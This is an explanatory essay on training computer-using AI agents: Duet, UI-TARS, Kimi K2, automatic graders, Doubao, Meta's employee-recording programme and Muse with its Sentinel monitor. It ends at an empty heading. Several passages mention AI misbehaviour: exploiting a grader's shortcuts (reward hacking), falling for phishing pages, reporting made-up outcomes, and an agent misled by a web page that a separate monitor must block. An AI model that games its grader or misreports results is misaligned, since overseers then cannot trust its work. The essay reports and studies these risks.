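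Separate software partly supervises Duet. One classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, decides whether to allow Duet's actions and is meant to block steps the user did not ask for. Another checks messages for sensitive information, such as credit card numbers. Duet also never sees the user's passwords. Operator's watch mode required the user to follow along on sensitive sites, so accurate automatic checks could save a lot of time. The user can't easily supervise Duet instead, because it can't show its browser (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*).

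Anthropic warned that this early version of Duet might misread a conversation or misjudge what is urgent. It also said that Duet was not "as strong" at personal errands such as booking tickets. Claude models do well on tests of computer use, which makes this limitation notable. By Anthropic's description, Duet is better suited to office work than to the errands that companies have promised to do for consumers since Facebook M.

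Anthropic designed Duet around Claude Opus 5.5, which it had released a month earlier, but it does not seem to have described any training specific to the app. The closest account is its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the previous model in the series. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, before post-training. It also uses workers from data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Human preferences therefore still played some part in Anthropic's training in 2026, but the company did not say whether workers compared written answers or an agent's actions.

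Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor in programming as an agent, computer use and long office tasks. Duet may be weaker at errands because Anthropic's practice tasks were more like Corecraft than a ticket website, though Anthropic has not said so. Ticket websites may also be harder for an agent to use, and Anthropic designed the app around work. According to Dotson, the company intends to adjust Duet based on what it learns from early users, which could mean further training or only changes to its instructions and safeguards.

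## Published recipes from ByteDance and Moonshot, and a phone assistant

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training only in outline, so outsiders can't tell how much each kind of data contributed to Operator or Claude. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, have published far more detail. ByteDance recorded and corrected a lot of work by hand, while Moonshot used models to make up tools, tasks and users. Other researchers have since trained the same starting model on different kinds of data, and their results are better evidence of what each kind adds than comparisons of finished products.

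### How ByteDance taught a model to use a screen

*UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that operates computers and phones from screenshots alone. The researchers started from Qwen2-VL, an open model that reads text and images, and trained it on about 50 billion tokens. The main versions have 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

The model first had to learn to read a screen, where an icon may cover only 10 by 10 pixels out of two million. Software recorded the type, text and position of each element in screenshots of websites, apps and operating systems. The researchers turned these records into exercises, such as describing a button, giving its coordinates, or spotting what had changed between two screenshots, which helps a model notice that a click has missed. This data is easy to collect because software can extract most of it, and public datasets alone supplied about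 18 million labelled elements.

Recordings of whole tasks were much scarcer. The public datasets that ByteDance used had about 145,000 from phones, 6,400 from websites and none from desktop computers. ByteDance therefore had annotators carry out tasks on PCs while a tool recorded the work. These recordings averaged 14.9 steps, about twice as many as the public ones from websites. ByteDance did not disclose how many recordings it collected.

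The recordings contained clicks without the reasons for them, so the researchers had a model write a reason for each. A model that is shown the click can easily produce a reason that would never have led to it. To avoid this, they also had an early version of UI-TARS generate several reasons and actions without seeing the recorded action, and kept a reason only if the action generated with it matched the recorded one. About six million online tutorials supplied further examples of how people explain software.

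With a single attempt, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on tests that resembled its training data when it wrote out reasons than when it didn't. But writing out reasons helped significantly on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks for which it had no matching training data. The AndroidWorld result matters more for a consumer assistant, because it constantly encounters unfamiliar pages.

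UI-TARS then practised on hundreds of virtual PCs. Simple rules removed attempts with obvious faults, such as clicks that changed nothing, and another model scored the rest. People reviewed some of the remaining attempts, found the step where each went wrong and kept only the part before it. The researchers trained UI-TARS on what was left, had the improved model make new attempts, and repeated the process.

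Finally, annotators corrected the model's mistakes. If UI-TARS was trying to bookmark a page but clicked the button that closes it, the annotator wrote down the correct action, which was to click the bookmark button. The annotator also wrote down how to recover, by reopening the page and trying again. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include recovery steps.

### Direct preference optimisation on a wrong click

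Each correction gave ByteDance a pair of actions for the same situation, one preferred to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the agent on these pairs without the separate reward model used in RLHF.

This works because the RLHF objective, with its drift penalty, has a known best solution. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, the best model $\pi^*$ satisfies

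$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised training and $Z(s)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(s)$ cancels. What remains depends only on the probabilities that the two models give to the actions. Let $\rho(a)$ be the probability of an action under the model in training, divided by its probability under the supervised model. With $a'$ for the corrected action and $a$ for the wrong one, the loss on one pair is

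$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(a') - \beta \log \rho(a)\big),$$

and training lowers its average over all the pairs.

In the bookmark example, suppose the supervised model clicks the right button 30 percent of the time and the close button 50 percent of the time, and let $\beta = 0.1$. Before DPO training, both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. The table shows two possible results of training.

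| | Clicks bookmark | Clicks close | Does something else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.693 |
| Result A | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.585 |
| Result B | 24% | 4% | 72% | 0.585 |

In result A, the right action becomes twice as likely and the wrong one a fifth as likely. The expression in brackets is $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.2) \approx 0.23$, and the loss falls to 0.585. Result B has the same loss, although the model now clicks the right button less often than before and usually does something else. DPO rewards only how much the right action gains relative to the wrong one, so a developer also needs training that makes the right action likely. UI-TARS got this training by imitating corrected actions before DPO.

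On OSWorld, with 15 steps allowed per task, DPO raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 18.8 to 22.7 percent and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17.7 to 18.7 percent. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so the larger model completed about 14 more and the smaller one about four more. Since the supervised model had already imitated corrections, most of this gain probably came from learning which actions to avoid.

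This is about the most direct published test of the strict claim. Human preferences between actions helped, but the large model reached more than four-fifths of its final score without using them as comparisons. The rest of the training data seems to have mattered more. Aguvis-72B, which another team trained from the same Qwen2-VL base, scored 10.3 percent, 8.5 points less than UI-TARS before DPO. The teams' methods also differed in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

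### What UI-TARS-2 changed

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) came out eight months later. The new model started from the company's own Seed 1.6, a much larger model with 230 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time. We therefore can't judge the training method by comparing its scores directly with those of the first UI-TARS. The report does give the new model's scores before and after reinforcement learning.

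ByteDance first changed how it collected human data. In a pilot, annotators had tried to add their reasons to recordings afterwards, but they could hardly remember them. The company then installed recording software on annotators' own computers and had them think aloud while they worked. It recruited experts for difficult tasks, and novices who had to search the web and learn by trial and error. The novices' recordings are useful because they show how a person recovers from mistakes.

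Annotators now corrected the model during the task. At each step, UI-TARS-2 proposed actions, and the annotator either accepted one or entered a better one. Annotators therefore supplied the right action for the screens the model itself reached, including those it reached by mistake.

The UI-TARS-2 report lists continued pretraining, supervised training and reinforcement learning as the training stages, but not DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model tried whole tasks and received its main reward at the end. The tasks included web research, games and errands on 690 websites. Programs graded the games, and a language model compared research answers with reference answers. The errands had no grading program or reference answer, so UI-TARS-2 graded its own attempts from the written history and the last five screenshots.

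Like WebGPT, UI-TARS-2 used PPO. Early in the project, the rewards predicted by PPO's second network often moved opposite to the actual rewards. ByteDance solved this by training that network alone before training the agent. In the company's preliminary tests, PPO then did clearly better than GRPO.

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
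| OSWorld (desktop computers) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phones) | 64.6% | 73.3% |

Most of the research tasks and errands ran in a browser, but the largest gain was on phones. This fits Anthropic's experience that practice in a few programs carries over to others. The gains were moderate compared with what the model could already do after supervised training, which included the human recordings and corrections.

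ByteDance checked the grader by comparing its grades with human labels on 300 attempts. The grader had an F1 score of 83.8. This score combines the share of passed attempts that really succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the grader passed. But the grader passed a relatively high number of failures. The researchers think training worked anyway because a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps, which deserve some reward. They also checked manually and found no substantial sign that the model had learned to exploit the grader. However, an assistant that books tables must detect failed bookings, and a grader that passes failures is poorly suited to teaching that.

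### When human demonstrations made a model worse

Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, took a 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model that scored 26.3 percent on OSWorld and trained it further on AgentNet, a public collection of 22,500 human demonstrations. Its score fell to between 8 and 10 percent. When they instead trained the original model on 93,000 trajectories produced by another model, the score rose to 45.0 percent.

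They blame annotator errors and the narrow range of the human data. Most demonstrations stay within one application, while the harder OSWorld tasks involve several. The starting model may have mattered too. UI-TARS had already learned from ByteDance's own recordings and corrections, so training it to imitate less careful demonstrations could overwrite better behavior.

The synthetic data came from Kimi K2.5, a later Moonshot model. It looked at a desktop, sometimes with a real spreadsheet or presentation open, and proposed a task and up to five conditions the task depended on, such as a certain file existing. For part of the data, it then checked these conditions and revised the task if any failed. Finally, it carried out the task.

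The comparison favours the synthetic data in several ways. Training on it lasted about 4,800 steps, against 750 for the human data, and 45.0 percent is the highest score the model reached during that training. After about 700 steps, the model trained on the best mixture of synthetic data had reached only 30.9 percent, though that is still far above the result with human data. Some of the synthetic tasks also began from OSWorld's own starting desktops, so they resembled the test. Kimi K2.5 was also much stronger than the model it taught, so the comparison is partly between one good teacher and many of uneven quality.

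The experiment therefore shows that a large number of human demonstrations can be worse than none for a model already able to act, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Even the synthetic method used some human data, since Kimi K2.5 received sample instructions from AgentNet as a guide to how users phrase requests.

### Kimi K2 and its invented tools

Moonshot had already used a large amount of generated data for Kimi K2, an open model it released in July 2025. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the company simulated most of what an agent would encounter because real services are costly to connect and raise privacy problems.

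Moonshot first collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more tools, in areas from smart homes to financial trading. It used these tools to create thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and set of tools, and generated tasks for them. Each task had a rubric listing what counted as success, which tools the agent would probably need and what to check along the way.

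In the restaurant example, one model would play the user and another the booking service. The simulated service might offer tables at 18:15 and 20:30, then record the agent's reservation so that later searches no longer showed that table. Moonshot also made the simulator sometimes fail or complete only part of a request. A judge model then compared the whole conversation with the rubric, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 only on the attempts that passed. This produced tens of thousands of examples without any real restaurant bookings.

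A simulated service may accept a request that a real one would reject. Moonshot acknowledged this limit and used real software where accuracy mattered most, especially in programming. It could run more than 10,000 coding sandboxes at once and use tests to check whether the code worked.

People still annotated some of Kimi K2's other training data, wrote rubrics and difficult instructions, and drafted the initial prompts for safety training. Moonshot also still used preference comparisons, mainly for tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, but Kimi K2 made most of them by choosing between pairs of its own answers. Moonshot had trained it to do this on a mixture of public and in-house preference data.

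Other developers have taken the same route. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on simulated tool use alone, without reinforcement learning devoted to it, produced a score of 60 on Tau²-Bench, a successor to the TAU-bench customer service test. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) finds that synthetic data is the core of agent training in the reports on Kimi K2, Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 and other leading models. It also criticizes the developers for releasing neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made it, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the process matter.

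*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a pipeline that can turn a phrase such as "flight booking" into a working practice environment. In a related method, a model simulates the tools because live MCP servers are too unstable for training on this scale. Requests in this method must contain every name, date and other value the agent needs. This makes them easier to complete and grade, but real users may leave out details, such as the exact time when they ask for a table "around seven". An agent trained only on complete requests would get little practice in deciding when to ask for missing details. *K2-Horizon* also includes longer conversations with a simulated user, which could teach this if the simulated user is as vague as real ones.

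### Why copying successes has limits

Kimi K2's tool training and UI-TARS's practice on virtual PCs both relied on keeping successful attempts and training the model to imitate them, a method researchers call filtered behaviour cloning. It needs no demonstrators once a model sometimes succeeds, but it discards the failed attempts, which make up much of what the model does.

One weakness of this filtering is that easy tasks dominate the training data. Suppose a model succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts at easy tasks and five of 100 attempts at hard ones. After filtering, 94 percent of the training data comes from tasks it could already do. The filter also discards all 115 failures, including those that went wrong only at the last step, so the model never learns which actions to avoid. If an attempt succeeds by luck despite three pointless clicks, those clicks go into the training data too.

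He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, compared this with rewards for single steps. Their agent first visited live websites to collect the situations it typically got into, then proposed several actions for each without carrying them out. A grader model used the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot marked with the target of the proposed click to judge whether each action would help. GRPO then made the approved actions more likely.

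They also tried a simpler reward that credited a proposed action if it matched the one in a successful attempt. This can penalize a good alternative, such as pressing Enter instead of clicking the search button, and it works only where a successful attempt exists. All the versions below start from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
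|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitation of filtered successes | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Step rewards by matching | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| Step rewards from a grader | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

Imitation helped on every test, but it added only 2.2 points on WebVoyager, while step rewards from a grader added 14.9. On Online-Mind2Web, the grader did no better than matching. WebVoyager was the test closest to the training tasks, so its figures probably overstate the gain a user would notice on other websites.

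In a further experiment, the grader could use only situations from successful attempts. WebVoyager scores then reached 36.6 or 36.8 percent, depending on the grader, compared with 34.7 percent for matching. Most of the remaining rise to 42.4 percent therefore seems to come from the failed attempts, which the other methods had to discard. UI-TARS had also made use of failed attempts, with annotators marking the wrong step and supplying a better one. In PRO-CUA a model did the marking, and a grader as small as the agent itself worked about as well as GPT-5 mini.

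None of this training used human demonstrations of the tasks, but Qwen3-VL could already complete more than a quarter of the WebVoyager tasks at the start because of whatever data its developers had trained it on. As with ChatGPT agent, the new training improved a model that already had the basic skills.

### How far automatic graders replace people

The grader in PRO-CUA judged actions before their effects were known. Other graders judge the completed attempt and differ mainly in how much of it they receive as input.

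Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, gave a model only the task and the final screenshot. Such a grader makes mistakes, so they measured how often it rejected a success, $e_+$, and how often it accepted a failure, $e_-$. They then replaced its verdict $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-} .$$

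If the grader rejects 10 percent of successes and accepts 20 percent of failures, an accepted attempt receives a reward of $0.8/0.7 \approx 1.14$ and a rejected one receives $-0.2/0.7 \approx -0.29$. The average reward is then $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29 \approx 1$ for a real success and 0 for a real failure, the same as with a perfect grader.

With this correction, training raised an agent's OSWorld score from 28.3 to 43.2 percent. Across three operating systems, the corrected rewards gave results 5.1 points better on average than the raw verdicts. But the formula corrects only for random errors, so an attempt that uses a shortcut the grader always accepts still receives a reward of 1.14. The method also needs true labels to estimate the error rates, and the researchers set aside 2,520 tasks, a third of their dataset, to provide them.

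A final screenshot might show the right item in a shopping basket, but not the wrong email that the agent sent on the way. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to grade each attempt from a recording, with one frame for each step. To keep long recordings manageable, their software drops plain backgrounds and any part of the screen that has not changed since an earlier frame.

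Their biggest difficulty was a shortage of failed attempts to learn from, since public datasets mostly contain successful ones. To make more, they had a model look at a successful recording and write a different instruction that would have been plausible on the same screen. A recording of somebody booking a table for four could become a failed attempt to book one for six. The model also marked the step where the mismatch became visible, and people checked the results.

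The finished grader, with 8 billion parameters, judged 84.7 percent of attempts correctly, compared with 75.0 percent for GPT-5.2. So a small specialized model can beat a much stronger general one at this job, though it still misjudges about 15 percent of attempts. The grader also depends heavily on earlier human work. Its training data consisted of about 23,000 human demonstrations, 7,000 attempts evaluated by people, and 23,000 OSWorld attempts graded by programs researchers had written.

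Models can write such programs too. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used four language models in turn to write a task, set up the computer for it, write the checking program and produce fake outcomes. One fake outcome was a complete success, and the others contained realistic mistakes, such as a missing step. A task entered the training set only if the program gave full marks to the success, almost none to the untouched computer and less than full marks to every mistake. In Surge's product recall, a list of only the fulfilled orders would make a good fake mistake, and a checking program that gave it full marks would fail this test.

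Kang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which scored 49.7 percent on OSWorld after supervised training and 54.2 percent after reinforcement learning with these programs. They had also trained the model to avoid hazards such as phishing pages and misleading pop-ups. The programs rewarded only completed tasks, and on a separate safety test the model avoided 66.3 percent of attacks before reinforcement learning and 64.3 percent afterwards. An assistant that still falls for more than a third of such attacks should not handle payments.

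These graders have largely taken over the repetitive work of judging each of the thousands of attempts a model makes in training. People still supply the labels used to test a grader, and many of the examples it learned from. A grader's errors also do less harm in training than they would to a user. As He and colleagues point out, training averages over many verdicts, whereas a grader that chooses an agent's next action can ruin a task with a single mistake. An automatic check that is 85 percent accurate could not replace the user's own confirmation of a flight.

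### The Doubao phone assistant

ByteDance brought this kind of agent to consumers in December 2025 with a preview of the Doubao phone assistant, named after its chatbot. It came on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that cost 3,499 yuan, or about $500. A user could ask it to compare a product's price across several shopping apps, order food or book a ticket, and it would read the screen and tap through the apps. It handed control back to the user for payments and identity checks.

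ZTE had given the assistant a system permission, unavailable to ordinary apps, to send taps to other apps, so the app makers did not have to build a connection for it. The assistant still worked only if the makers allowed those taps. Within days, users reported that WeChat had warned them of unusual activity or logged them out. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that its existing security checks had probably responded to the assistant. ByteDance then switched off the assistant's control of WeChat. Users reported similar problems with Taobao, Alipay and several banking apps.

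On 5 December ByteDance announced that the assistant would also stop operating banking and payment apps, collecting rewards that apps offer for activity, and playing certain competitive games. App companies were understandably cautious, since software that taps through a payment screen looks much like fraud, but shopping companies also stand to lose advertising if customers stop looking at their apps. Training the model with more demonstrations or better reward signals would not have resolved these objections. The limits date from the assistant's first week, so they are a poor guide to what it could do a year later.

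Chinese press reports at the launch described the assistant's model as a private version of UI-TARS, adapted for phones. If that is right, its training probably included the screen reading, the recorded tasks and some of the reinforcement learning used for UI-TARS. ByteDance does not seem to have published which of these steps it used for the product, what phone data it added, or how often the assistant completed its tasks.

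The published models give an idea of one compromise a phone assistant has to make, between speed and accuracy. UI-TARS-2 took about 4.0 seconds for each step, and ByteDance cut this to 2.5 seconds by storing the model's numbers less precisely. An errand of 20 steps would then take 50 seconds instead of 80. But the change also lowered the model's OSWorld score from 47.5 to 44.4 percent, which erased about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning on that test.

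## Meta's recordings of employees at work, and the Muse agent

ByteDance had annotators think aloud while they worked, because what they were doing wasn't clear from their clicks alone. In April 2026 Meta tried a cheaper source of data, recording its own employees as they did their normal work. Meta stopped after about two months, when the data turned out to be visible across the company. In September it released Muse, a personal agent that sends emails, fills in forms and books travel. By default, Meta also gets a different kind of training data from Muse.

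Meta does not seem to have said that it used the recordings to train Muse. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in July that no employee data had gone into AI training.

### Recording the working day

On 21 April a Meta AI researcher told colleagues in a memo that the company was installing new software, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), on its US employees' computers. It would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. According to the memo, Meta's models still had trouble with tasks such as choosing from drop-down menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that models meant to help people do everyday tasks on computers needed "real examples of how people actually use them", as Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes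 for AI training data* (2026) reported.

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, had complained of such a shortage in 2024, when he led the data company Scale AI. He said that for many capabilities "the biggest blocker is actually a lack of data", and that no pool of valuable agent data existed. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* cited the remark and described how employees reacted to MCI. They asked how Meta would avoid recording their health and financial information, since the tool could observe them in Gmail. Bosworth advised them not to check personal email on a work computer, and said there was no way to opt out. Meta did not install the tool in Europe, where privacy and labour laws are stricter.

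The tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites. Within weeks, internal documents showed that it was also capturing data from outside the United States, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported. By early June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against it, according to Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026). Later reports put the number between 1,600 and nearly 2,000. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and let some request an exemption, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). One employee told the BBC that this was "just an attempt at damage control" (*Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears*).

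Later that month, a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone inside the company could open the data. The exposed material filled 45,000 database tables and included private conversations, information about staff performance, and the full text of prompts, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta paused MCI the same day. According to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, the company said it had no sign that any employee had improperly looked at the data, and it told reporters about the pause before telling its own staff.

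### What a recording of ordinary work contains

Web text rarely describes the details of using a computer. Someone writing a help page might tell readers to choose their office from a menu, but has no reason to mention that the list is long, that the pointer has to stay inside it, or that typing "S" jumps to Seattle. A recording captures these details and their timing. It can also show how people notice and fix mistakes, as when an employee hesitates over a menu, picks Menlo Park, then reopens the menu and picks Seattle. Deliberate demonstrations rarely include such corrections. Menus and date pickers matter for errands too, and OpenAI's developers had called date picking the hardest task for ChatGPT agent.

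However, nobody tells the recorder what the employee is trying to do. A demonstration normally begins with an instruction, so a model can learn which action suits which request. Without one, a model learns an average over all the goals that people might have had. If $h$ is everything on the record so far, $a$ the next action and $g$ a possible goal, imitation teaches

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h, g).$$

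Suppose 60 percent of employees who fill in an expense form choose Menlo Park, 25 percent New York and 15 percent Seattle. A model trained only on these recordings would learn to open the menu, but it would tend to choose Menlo Park even for somebody who wanted Seattle. The problem is smaller if an email with a Seattle hotel receipt is open on the screen, because the model can infer much of the goal from that history. But people switch between a chat, a spreadsheet and a form every few minutes, so before using the history, a developer has to work out which clicks belong to the same task.

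A model could look at each recording afterwards and write a plausible instruction for it, much as ByteDance had a model write the reasons behind its annotators' clicks. But if an employee wanted Seattle, chose Menlo Park and never noticed, the model would probably write "file this under Menlo Park". The recording would still be a valid example of filing something under Menlo Park, but nothing in it would show that the employee had made a mistake.

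The recordings also don't show whether the work succeeded. The finance department may question a form a week after an employee submits it, and the recording of the submission won't include that. Corrections provide some of the missing information. When an employee replaces Menlo Park with Seattle, a developer has two actions for the same situation and some evidence that the employee preferred the second, although the employee may have just changed plans. ByteDance used this kind of pair for direct preference optimisation. A developer would also have to keep the model from imitating the mistake along with the correction.

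If the snapshots really were only occasional, some clicks would have no picture of what was under the pointer, and a click's position means little without one.

Facebook M's recordings had one advantage over Meta's recordings of employees, which was that each began with a message in which the user stated what they wanted. Some of Meta's new data may have shared this advantage, because an employee who asks an AI agent to do something states a goal in the prompt. The employee then either accepts the result or steps in. Bosworth seems to have valued these interventions, since he wanted agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". They resemble the corrections that ByteDance's annotators made while UI-TARS-2 was working, except that Meta's employees would have made them in the course of their jobs.

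### Too much of the same thing

Bosworth later gave a scientific reason for relaxing the rules. He told Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, that MCI was collecting too many similar examples. "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing," he said in the interview, which The Next Web described in *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*.

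A formula from survey statistics shows how strong this effect can be. If $m$ recordings of the same task resemble each other with correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average they are worth only

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, a thousand recordings of the same expense form are worth about five, and a million are still worth about five. Training a model is not the same as estimating an average, so the numbers are only an analogy. But they show why Meta could exempt some employees without losing much, provided the rest did varied work.

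The explanation was also convenient for a company facing a staff revolt. Bosworth said Meta expanded the opt-outs a couple of weeks after the launch, but the reports of 30-minute pauses date from about six weeks after the launch, when the petition already had many signatures. Pressure from staff explains that timing at least as well as the scientific reason does. The underlying point is still plausible and is consistent with the ProCUA experiment, in which a narrow set of human demonstrations made a capable model worse.

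Meta's recordings would also have had limited variety. The tool covered more than 200 apps and websites, but it recorded people doing their jobs at a technology company. They would have produced many examples of using calendars and email, and probably few of booking a ferry or returning a pair of shoes.

### Whether Meta used the recordings

Bosworth told a staff meeting on 2 July that a review of the security incident indicated that no employee data had been used in AI training, according to Paul and Rozen of Reuters. He added that if Meta restarted MCI, only employees who opted in would take part. In the interview with Thompson, he said the exposure happened because a researcher "working downstream with that data" had put a transformed version of it in the wrong place. Somebody had therefore begun to process the recordings, but this is compatible with what Bosworth told staff, since data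 usually needs a lot of preparation before a model trains on it.

As of mid-September, MCI was still suspended and Meta had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained models on it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which cited Business Insider. The only direct statement on the matter is Bosworth's remark, made two months before Muse came out.

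MCI is therefore good evidence of what Meta thought its models lacked. In 2026, Meta had a capable pretrained model, enormous computing power and part-ownership of one of the largest data companies, yet its researchers still wanted recordings of people using menus. MCI does not show that such recordings help. If Bosworth was right and Meta did not use the recordings later, it released Muse without them, though it may have used other human demonstrations.

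### Muse and the Sentinel

Meta had started work on Muse well before it suspended MCI. Staff called the agent Hatch, and Meta modelled it on OpenClaw. Reuters' *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users* cited an earlier report that Meta aimed to finish internal testing by the end of June. Meta released Muse only to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

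People write to Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud with its own browser, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* gives examples of tasks, such as selling a car, lowering a bill and turning a saved recipe video into a grocery list. Muse also remembers details a user mentioned once, such as a friend's diet, and uses them later without a reminder.

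Meta put a second agent, called Sentinel, on the same machine but isolated it from Muse. Muse can only propose actions, such as emailing a restaurant, and Sentinel then allows them, blocks them or asks the user. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Users can let Muse read email but not send it, or give permission for one transaction or a limited period. Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them.

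A separate agent like Sentinel can stop an action even when a web page has misled Muse, or when Muse has lost an instruction, as OpenClaw did in Summer Yue's inbox. It is less useful against mistakes that look like normal behaviour. Muse has permission to email the restaurant, for example, so Sentinel would need information about the user's plans to catch a request for a table on the wrong Friday.

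Muse also asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but it takes lower-risk actions without asking if the user has already authorised them. Meta's executives told Axios (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026) that they were wary of asking too often, because people start to approve everything by reflex. Unlike Anthropic's Duet, Muse lets the user see its browser, and it keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do.

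Meta made Muse cheaper to try than OpenAI's dots, which came out three weeks later. The basic version is free, and subscriptions for heavier use cost $20 or $100 a month. Wang expects the free version to be enough for the vast majority of users.

### How Meta trained the model behind Muse

Meta needed a better model before it could offer any of this. Critics widely panned Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Meta had billions of users and far more money than most of its competitors, but these had not made up for a weak model. It then rebuilt its AI research and released the first Muse Spark model a year after Llama 4. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark was competitive with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not ahead of them overall. It was weaker at programming, scoring 47 on an independent coding index compared with 57 for GPT-5.4, according to *Life After Llama*.

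Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, six days before Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) says the company trained it "across a diverse set of harnesses", meaning many scaffolds. A model that practises in only one scaffold may learn that scaffold's habits, such as what the search tool is called or how it reports errors. If the names and formats vary, the model has to read each tool's description. This helps a personal agent because every user connects a different set of apps.

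Meta also trained the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, to seek help when it gets stuck, and to confirm consequential actions. A question is worth asking if the expected cost of guessing wrong exceeds the cost of the interruption. With $q$ as the chance that the model's best guess is right, $C$ the cost of a mistake and $c$ the cost of a question, the model should ask when

$$(1-q)\,C > c .$$

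Suppose the model is 70 percent sure that 18:15 will do for "around seven". If a wrong booking would waste 20 minutes of the user's time, the expected loss from booking without asking is $0.3 \times 20 = 6$ minutes. Answering a question takes the user one minute, so the model should ask. If the model is equally sure which song the user wants, and the user can skip a wrong one in a minute, the expected loss is 0.3 minutes, so the model should play the song without asking.

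Both $C$ and $c$ depend on how people feel about mistakes and interruptions. Developers could estimate them from human judgements, write them into a rubric, or have a model play the user and react to needless questions. Meta has not said which of these it used, so we can't tell from Muse Spark whether preference comparisons were necessary even here.

Meta also wanted the model to recognise when it had run into trouble "instead of hallucinating outcomes". A similar fault led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later.

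### Muse Wonder and unfamiliar tasks

On 12 October Meta introduced two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It said they built on its work in pretraining and reinforcement learning, but did not say how much each contributed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) stresses two abilities. Active Memory means keeping details about a user across conversations and retrieving them when relevant. Active Focus means continuing to work on a hard goal by trying other approaches when one fails. Meta planned to add Muse Wonder to Muse soon, starting with subscribers, and later to use it to develop specialised models for everyone else.

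Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and the larger Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort, comparing their scores on familiar tasks, which it had targeted in post-training, with their scores on unfamiliar tasks, which it had not. Both models did better on unfamiliar tasks when they reasoned longer. But at a given score on familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark's results would have predicted. As a hypothetical example, if both models solved 60 percent of the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full might solve 45 percent of the unfamiliar ones and Muse Spark 40 percent.

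Meta's explanation is that post-training improves a larger and stronger pretrained model on a wider range of tasks. This fits the experience with Claude's first computer-use model, and again suggests that a stronger pretrained model needs fewer examples of each errand. But Meta did not describe giving two pretrained models exactly the same post-training, so better post-training may account for some of the difference. Meta also chose which tasks counted as unfamiliar.

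### Honeymoons, pizza and tickets

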